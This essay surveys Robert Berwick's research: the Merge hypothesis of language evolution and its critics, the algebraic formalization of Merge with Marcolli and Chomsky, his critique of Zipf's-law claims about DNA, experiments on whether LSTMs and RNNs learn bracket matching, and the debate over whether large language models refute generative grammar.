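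Berwick and Chomsky also suggest what may have changed in the brain. In adults, bundles of nerve fibers form a ring between areas that may store words and Broca's area, which is important for syntax. One part of the ring is immature in newborns and starts working at about two or three, when children's grammar is developing quickly. In macaques, a small gap separates two of the bundles. A small genetic change might have closed it. Berwick and Chomsky call this speculative, and many other abilities also develop at that age.

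Their last premise is that Merge served thought before it served speech. The first person to have it could have used it to plan and reason, even with nobody to talk to. As evidence, they point to "Guess what boys eat", where a second copy of "what" after "eat" goes unpronounced. Leaving it out saves the speaker effort, but the listener then has to find the gap. They argue that a system designed for communication would have kept the copy. But speakers often shorten things to save effort, even in systems that are plainly for communication.

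They also cite experiments by Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues, who hid an object in a corner of a room and then disoriented their subjects. Adults could combine the shape of the room with the color of a wall to find the object. Young children could not, and adults did no better than the children when they had to repeat speech they were listening to. The results fit the idea that language joins different kinds of information in the mind, though they don't show that language first evolved for this.

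One of the book's more unusual arguments is that a beneficial mutation can easily die out by chance. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers 10% more children on average. Berwick and Chomsky calculate that a single new copy still has a 33% chance of disappearing within one generation. Extending their calculation over later generations gives about an 82% chance that it eventually dies out. They criticize other writers on language evolution for ignoring this, but acknowledge that it is just as much of a problem for a theory that relies on one mutation.

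### Birdsong and FOXP2

Berwick had worked on the evolution of language for years before the book. At a conference in Edinburgh in 1996, he proposed an updated version of Darwin's theory that language developed from song, using modern ideas about rhythm in language. A year later he published "Syntax facit saltum" ("syntax makes a leap"), an article whose title plays on the old maxim that nature makes no leaps. *Human language evolution* (2021), a paper sympathetic to the theory, cites him for the view that "All you need is Merge".

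Birdsong is useful to the theory because it separates vocal learning from syntax. Songbirds learn their songs by imitation, much as infants learn to speak, but great apes can't learn sounds this way. Humans and songbirds, unlike chickens and macaques, have a direct connection from the part of the brain that controls the voice to the nerve cells that operate it. Some of the same genes also show raised or lowered activity in the matching brain regions of humans and songbirds. Berwick and Chomsky conclude that vocal learning evolved separately in the two groups and perhaps requires only 100 to 200 genes. In 2011 Berwick and three colleagues showed that a learner could acquire the sound patterns of birdsong from a manageable number of examples. Bolhuis and colleagues found no evidence that these patterns have the hierarchical structure of sentences.

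The gene FOXP2 became famous because a mutation in it causes a severe inherited speech disorder. Some researchers suggested that changes in the gene had led to human language. Berwick called this very unlikely in the 2008 MIT News article *No easy answers in evolution of human language*. He compared the gene to a computer's printer, which is part of the system but not fundamental to it.

*Why Only Us* repeats the comparison with more evidence. Affected members of the family in which the disorder was discovered have trouble with other movements as well as those of the mouth. Mice with a similar mutation are slow to learn rapid motor skills. Neanderthals seem to have had the same FOXP2 protein as modern humans. If Berwick and Chomsky are right that Neanderthals lacked language, the protein alone cannot explain why modern humans have language.

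In 2008 Berwick also said that language almost certainly resulted from a complex interplay of factors, and that researchers might never be able to connect it to specific genetic changes. He dismissed the FOXP2 story as a chain of speculative steps, but the argument of *Why Only Us* is one too, and it ends with a minor mutation that nobody has identified.

### The argument over half-Merge

Pedro Tiago Martins and Cedric Boeckx, linguists in Barcelona, accept that Merge is a good description of what speakers can do, but in *Language evolution and complexity considerations* (2019) they deny that a simple operation must have a simple evolutionary history. They point out that it is hard to imagine half of counting or half of walking on two legs, yet nobody concludes that either came from a single mutation. A brain may need many genetic changes before it can carry out an operation that takes one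 line to define. Martins and Boeckx know of no new behavior in any species that arose from a single mutation.

They sketched a possible alternative history with two steps. In it, the ability to combine separate items (external Merge) came first and allowed nested sentences such as "The cat the dog chased escaped". The ability to reuse part of a structure (internal Merge) came later and allowed the crossing patterns found in Swiss German, where the links between nouns and verbs overlap.

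Martins and Boeckx also questioned the dates. Newer evidence suggests that modern humans arose from several populations in Africa and left the continent more than once, beginning as early as 120,000 years ago. Martins and Boeckx cited a simulation based on Berwick and Chomsky's own assumptions, in which several mutations with small benefits were much more likely than one with a huge benefit.

In *All or nothing*, Berwick and Chomsky (2019) agreed that it would be a fallacy to infer the number of evolutionary steps from the simplicity of an operation, and said they had never done so. They objected to splitting Merge into external and internal Merge. External Merge adds the condition that the two items are separate, and internal Merge adds the condition that one is part of the other. Each is therefore more complicated than plain Merge, so a theory that puts them first has more to explain.

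They also found errors in the two-step history. Internal Merge produces nested patterns too, even in "Where are you going?" It also requires less searching than external Merge, because the search covers only one structure rather than the whole vocabulary. Martins and Boeckx had also ranked the two abilities on a scale designed for ordered strings of words, but Merge produces unordered sets.

This is a good answer to the two-step history, but Martins and Boeckx had offered that history only as an illustration. Berwick and Chomsky do not discuss the simulation or the archaeology. They also assume that a limited ability must be a full ability plus a restriction, which is true of the definitions but need not be true of brains. For example, an animal could count to three without having an unlimited ability to count and a rule that stops it at three.

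*Minimalism in the Light of Biology* (2019) contains the related criticism that Berwick and Chomsky use one word for three separate properties: combining items in pairs, doing so repeatedly, and moving phrases. Once both sides agree that a simple definition doesn't imply a single mutation, the case for one has to come from genetics and neuroscience, where there is still little evidence.

### Merge as algebra

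Berwick and Chomsky's latest project, with the mathematician Matilde Marcolli, makes Merge precise. Marcolli, Chomsky and Berwick (2023), in *Mathematical Structure of Syntactic Merge*, set out the theory that the three developed into a 2025 book of the same name, which also covers large language models. They start with a set of words and grammatical features and define Merge as

M(α, β) = {α, β}

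Here α and β can be words or anything that Merge has already built. All these structures together form what mathematicians call a free, commutative, non-associative magma. A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two members into another member. "Commutative" means that order makes no difference, so {green, ball} is the same as {ball, green}. "Non-associative" means that grouping matters, so {the, {green, ball}} is different from {{the, green}, ball}. "Free" means that no further equations make different structures equal.

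To build {the, {green, ball}}, start with the three words in a workspace, which is the collection of everything currently available to Merge:

1. The workspace contains "the", "green" and "ball".
2. Merge combines "green" and "ball". The workspace now contains "the" and {green, ball}.
3. Merge combines these two. The workspace now contains only {the, {green, ball}}.

The number of separate objects falls from three to two to one, while the number of parts inside them that Merge could still use rises from zero to two to four. Berwick and Chomsky treat word order as part of turning structure into speech, so "the" comes first in spoken English but not in the set.

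The definition of M covers this example but not phrases that move. If Merge takes "what" from {boys, {eat, what}} and puts it at the front, the theory has to specify what happens to the original. It also has to distinguish two copies of one word from two separate uses of the same word, like both instances of "the" in "The dog chased the cat". The workspace keeps track of this, and a Hopf algebra supplies the operations. A Hopf algebra has a product that puts things together and a matching coproduct that takes them apart. Physicists use such algebras in quantum field theory for calculations with diagrams that contain smaller diagrams.

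The product here places workspaces side by side. The coproduct lists every way to take parts out of a structure, along with what remains. For {boys, {eat, what}}, one entry is "what" together with {boys, eat}. Merge combines these two into {what, {boys, eat}}, so "what" has moved and its lower copy is gone. The same formula covers ordinary phrase building, in which Merge combines two whole objects from the workspace.

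Marcolli and colleagues show that some properties linguists had simply required of Merge, including the removal of lower copies, follow from the algebra. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they chose the algebra with those properties as a guide. A more informative result is that Merge has to combine exactly two things. If it always combined three, it could build phrases of three, five or seven words, but never of two or four. It would also produce structures that languages don't have.

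Marcolli and Berwick (2025) have since considered, in *Encoding Syntactic Objects and Merge Operations in Function Spaces*, how a brain could carry out Merge. They suppose that the brain represents each word as a wave, and they prove that combining waves using Rényi entropy, a measure of information, keeps every structure distinct. A circuit could do this by repeating one simple operation on two inputs. Adding the waves would not keep structures distinct, because the sum is the same however one groups them, so {the, {green, ball}} would become identical to {{the, green}, ball}.

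They present this as a proof that such a system is possible, and do not claim that the brain works this way. Marcolli and Berwick also say it is hard to think of an experiment that would give direct access to Merge, because the sentences people produce have already passed through further constraints on word order and meaning. This makes the theory as difficult to refute as it is to confirm.

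## What does he think statistics can show about DNA and about language?

Berwick's work on evolution grew out of a longer interest in computational biology. In 2005 he taught an MIT course called Computational Evolutionary Biology, and in the mid-1990s he wrote two pieces about whether DNA is a language. Those pieces and his later criticism of neural networks both concern how much the statistics of some data can tell us about the process that produced it.

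### Zipf's law

In ordinary text, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on, a pattern called Zipf's law. In 1994 the physicist Rosario Mantegna and colleagues treated short strings of DNA letters as words and reported that noncoding DNA, the part that does not specify proteins, follows the law more closely than coding DNA does. They concluded that noncoding DNA is more like a natural language.

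In *A Note on Zipf's Law, Natural Languages, and Noncoding DNA Regions* (1995), Niyogi and Berwick called this conclusion "rather farfetched". In a more general version of Zipf's law, a word's frequency is proportional to 1/r^ξ, where r is its rank and the exponent ξ is 1 in the classic case. The table gives the exponents that Mantegna's group found and what each implies for the tenth most common word.

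| | Exponent ξ | Frequency of tenth word, relative to first |
|---|---|---|
| Coding DNA | 0.286 | 52% |
| Noncoding DNA | 0.386 | 41% |
| Natural language | 0.57 | 27% |
| Classic Zipf's law | 1 | 10% |

Noncoding DNA is closer to language than coding DNA is, but it is even closer to coding DNA. Niyogi and Berwick wanted significance tests. They also pointed out that the group's other evidence, the lower entropy (or unpredictability) of noncoding DNA, follows from the exponents, so it adds nothing new.

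Their main objection was that a process can follow Zipf's law without having any grammar. For example, a four-sided die can be weighted so that the chance of side i is proportional to 1/i, which makes the four chances 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. If each side stands for a word and the die is thrown repeatedly, the second word appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and the fourth a quarter as often. The resulting text follows Zipf's law even though each throw is independent of the one before.

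Niyogi and Berwick then built a grammar for four words that produces eight different sentences. The first word appears in every sentence of the text, the second in 1/2 of them, the third in 1/3 and the fourth in 1/4, so this text follows the law exactly too. A fit to Zipf's law therefore cannot show whether a die or a grammar produced a text, let alone whether the grammar resembles that of English. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot made much the same point in 1961.

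In general, a statistical fit does not identify the process behind the data. But this example depends on a very weak statistic, since word frequencies ignore order. The die produces the first word twice in a row in 23% of pairs of consecutive throws, which never happens inside a sentence of the grammar. Counting pairs of adjacent words would distinguish the two processes.

### The language of the genes

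Other researchers had tried to place DNA in the standard classes of formal languages. They noted, for example, that it contains palindromes, and that no finite-state grammar (the simplest class) can generate all palindromes and nothing else. In *The Language of the Genes* (1996), Berwick noticed a gap in this argument. The set of all strings of A, C, G and T contains every palindrome, and a finite-state grammar can generate that set. He thought researchers could usually repair such proofs, but he doubted that the exercise would teach biologists much.

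Berwick concluded that DNA is more like a program in an unknown programming language than like a human language. He argued that human syntax needs only one operation for joining neighboring phrases, an early version of Merge. This would explain why grammars relate a verb to its object but never relate a subject directly to an object, since the operation never joins those two. He saw no such simple principle in how cells cut, splice and read genes. He compared the biologists' task to working out from a spreadsheet's inputs and outputs whether its author had used C, Fortran or Pascal.

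The chapter also criticizes statistical learning. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as the output of a chain of unseen states, each depending only on the one before. Such models work well for speech sounds but badly for sentences like "How many guys do you think were arrested?", where "were" has to agree with the distant "guys". Berwick argued that adding phrases to the model is not enough. The usual training method tends to group "walking" with "on" in "walking on air", because it settles on an analysis that no small change improves.

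He thought neural networks had a similar limitation, in that they could fit a curve to variables a scientist had already chosen but could not invent new ones. This has not held up for language. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) describes how researchers have since found growing evidence of grammatical structure in the internal states of language models, although nobody built that structure in.

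### Can a network learn to match brackets?

By 2018 neural networks were doing well on many language tasks, and Berwick wanted to know whether they had learned rules or only correlations. In *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) tested a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design that reads a sequence one item at a time and was widely used before transformers. They generated a million strings, each made of 100 square and curly brackets, and trained the network on half of them. The network had to read the start of a string and predict which type of closing bracket came next. After "{ [ ]", for example, only the curly bracket is still open, so the answer is "}".

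Strings of brackets have no word meanings or common phrases that could help a network guess. They are also a more general test than they seem, because you can produce any context-free language from matched brackets by filtering the strings with a finite-state grammar and relabeling the symbols. The correct method is to keep a list of open brackets and remove the last one when it closes. At most 50 brackets can be open at once in these strings, so 50 bits of memory are enough.

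With 50 hidden units (the network's memory cells), the LSTM made errors on only 0.38% of test cases. But the number of units it needed to stay below 5% error grew exponentially with the distance between matching brackets and with the depth of nesting. The network also generalized poorly. When Sennhauser and Berwick trained 10-unit versions on every other distance or depth, errors were 5.4 times higher on the distances left out of training and 5.9 times higher on the omitted depths. Larger networks did relatively worse, and generalizing was harder still when training left out all the long distances or deep nesting.

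Sennhauser and Berwick concluded that this network had learned a statistical approximation, because one with the right rules would generalize. That follows if "the right rules" means the exact rules, but the network may still have learned part of the solution. When they examined the memory of a 20-unit network, they could recover the type of the fourth-to-last bracket with less than 1.8% error if it still mattered for later predictions, and with 33% error if it didn't. Guessing would give 50% error. The network had learned to discard brackets that had already been closed, which is a large part of the correct method.

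People also have trouble with deeply nested sentences. Few can follow "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" on first hearing, and linguists in Chomsky's tradition attribute this to limited memory, not ignorance of the rule. Futrell and Mahowald argue that the same distinction between knowledge and performance can apply to a neural network.

Later work on recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, partly supports Berwick. In *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yellin and Weiss (2021) summarized several studies in which these networks reached high accuracy but got worse as brackets moved much further apart or nested much more deeply. They then extracted a series of finite-state approximations from trained networks and used the pattern by which each extended the last to reconstruct a context-free grammar that also covers deeper strings. Although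 the networks did not apply the full rule themselves, another program could recover it from their behavior.

### What a network can do in principle

In *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019), Korsky and Berwick proved that a simple recurrent network with hand-chosen weights can match brackets perfectly if it stores numbers with unlimited precision.

The trick is to store the whole list of open brackets in a single number s, which starts at 0. For two types of bracket, the rules are:

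- "[" changes s to s/5 + 2/5, and "]" changes it to 5s − 2.
- "{" changes s to s/5 + 4/5, and "}" changes it to 5s − 4.

Reading "{ [ ] }" gives 0.8, 0.56, 0.8 and 0, which means every bracket has closed. Other units check for brackets of the wrong type, and six hidden units are enough in total. Korsky and Berwick also proved a similar result for gated recurrent units, a close relative of LSTMs, but only by allowing infinite weights.

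Every additional level of nesting needs another digit of s, so a network with limited precision eventually runs out of digits. Korsky and Berwick proved that such a network can recognize exactly the languages that a finite-state machine can. The same limit applies to any real computer, and it is less serious than it sounds. Fifty units storing 32 bits each have 2^1600 possible states, while a list of up to 50 open brackets of two types has only about 2^51.

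The proofs suggest that the 2018 network failed because training did not find the right solution, even though a recurrent network could represent it. Korsky and Berwick left open whether any newer design readily generalizes beyond its training examples.

There is now some evidence that transformers do. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2025 experiment by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues, who trained transformers on English-like text in which the subject was always right next to its verb. The text fit two rules equally well, since the verb could be agreeing with its subject or with the nearest noun. Tested on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the models preferred "is" to "are", as people do. They had learned the rule based on structure without seeing an example that required it. Berwick and Chomsky attribute this kind of choice to inborn limits on grammar, though the experiment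 tested only one rule, agreement.

Berwick's earlier expectations look too pessimistic in this light. As Futrell and Mahowald point out, he and his co-authors doubted in 2011 that recurrent networks could do much better than counts of word pairs. In October 2021 he gave a talk at a conference in Banff, Canada, called *The Failure of Deep Neural Networks to Capture Human Language's Cognitive Core*. The bracket experiment is weak support for such a broad conclusion, since it tested one older design on an artificial language. His criticism is about neural networks as accounts of human language, and he does not seem to have taken a public position on AI risk or governance.

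### Are transformers compatible with Merge?

Some researchers think the success of large language models refutes generative grammar. Marcolli, Berwick and Chomsky responded in *Syntax-Semantics Interface* (2023), in a section that begins "No, they don't", and included the argument in their 2025 book. Their argument concerns attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much the representation of each word depends on each of the other words.

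A transformer represents every word as a vector, a list of numbers, and computes two further vectors from it, a query and a key. To find how much word i attends to word j, it multiplies the query of i by the key of j (an inner product), which gives a score. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

A(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

Suppose the scores from "eat" are 1 for "boys", 0 for "eat" itself and 2 for "apples". The weights are then 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67.

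Merge builds the tree {boys, {eat, apples}}, whose head is the verb "eat". Marcolli and colleagues take the largest weight from the head to any word in the tree. Here that is 0.67, for "apples", the object of the verb. They call a grammatical relation detectable if some choice of queries and keys gives the right word the largest weight across a large collection of trees. Christopher Manning and colleagues had already found relations of this kind in the attention weights of a trained transformer.

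The rule that assigns these numbers to trees fits into the same algebra that Marcolli and colleagues use for Merge. They conclude that transformers are not fundamentally incompatible with generative syntax, but that they "most certainly" do not work like human brains, at least in anything close to their present form. They contrast the small amount of language children hear with the "overwhelming richness of the stimulus" in a model's training data.

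The compatibility result proves rather little. Marcolli and colleagues describe their formalism as very general and say that any way of choosing heads would work. Any attention weights would work too, including an untrained network's random ones, because one of them is always the largest. The linguist supplies the tree in every case, and even the wrong tree {{boys, eat}, apples} gives 0.67 if "eat" is its head. The values differ only for the smaller phrases, where {eat, apples} still gives 0.67 but {boys, eat} gives 0.24.

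Niyogi and Berwick made a similar objection about Zipf's law. A description that fits so many different systems cannot show that one of them uses Merge. Manning's results are more informative, because the weights of a trained model might not have lined up with grammar. Marcolli and colleagues also simplify the transformer. They ignore word order, although chatbots generally read from left to right, and they use a single set of attention weights, although real models run many sets in parallel.

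They compare language models to particle detectors, which record traces of physical processes in a mass of noisy data without refuting the theory of those processes. Recovering syntax from a model's weights would likewise be possible but hard, and the difficulty might grow quickly with the depth of the syntax trees. The comparison works for phrase structure in general but gives less support to Merge in particular, since rival theories of grammar would also predict traces of phrases.

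### The case against

Piantadosi argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that transformers learned grammar without any of the principles that Chomsky's followers considered necessary, such as binary branching or inborn limits on movement. If a learner can succeed without these principles, its success is not evidence for them. His argument does not depend on transformers being incompatible with Merge.

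Chomsky has compared language models to a physical theory that consists of the words "Anything goes". They could learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, he argues, so they cannot explain why human languages are the way they are. Piantadosi replies that a trained model carries out one specific computation. He compares training to a physicist who is unsure whether gravity weakens with distance or with distance squared, and writes

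F = α/r + (1 − α)/r²

Fitting α to measurements is a way to choose between the two theories. Training a network similarly selects from a vast number of theories, although it is much harder to tell which one was selected. Network designs that are equally powerful in principle also differ in how well they learn. LSTMs, for instance, learn language less well than transformers, which is a clue to what learning requires.

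Futrell and Mahowald see language models as working proof that a learner can learn much of a language with graded, statistical knowledge, but they don't think the models replace linguistic theory. They also question whether a theory should have to rule out impossible languages, because the evidence that people cannot learn such languages is limited. In one experiment, German speakers learned invented rules of a supposedly impossible kind as accurately as real rules of Italian and Japanese, although their brain activity differed.

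Berwick's strongest remaining argument is that language models train on far more language than a child hears. Piantadosi accepts that they train on at least a few thousand times as much. If a model trains on 300 billion words, a child would hear about 100 million words or fewer. If the model needs all 300 billion, its success shows that grammar can be learned from text without Merge built in, but not that a child could learn it that way.

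Studies of smaller training sets have had mixed results. Piantadosi cites a 2020 study in which models learned most features of syntax and meaning from 10 to 100 million words, and further training went mostly toward other things, such as knowledge of the world. Marcolli and colleagues cite a 2023 study, co-written by Berwick's former student Charles Yang, in which models trained on small amounts of data did much worse than people on a varied set of sentences. The choice of test matters, since Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that simple counts of word sequences do fairly well on parts of one popular test.

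Piantadosi predicted that small changes to the models' design would let them learn from child-sized amounts of text, which is the aim of a competition called the BabyLM Challenge. If he is right, Berwick and Chomsky could no longer argue that children hear too little to learn grammar without inborn help specific to language. They could still argue that children have such help, but they would need other evidence, such as children's mistakes and the order in which children learn constructions.
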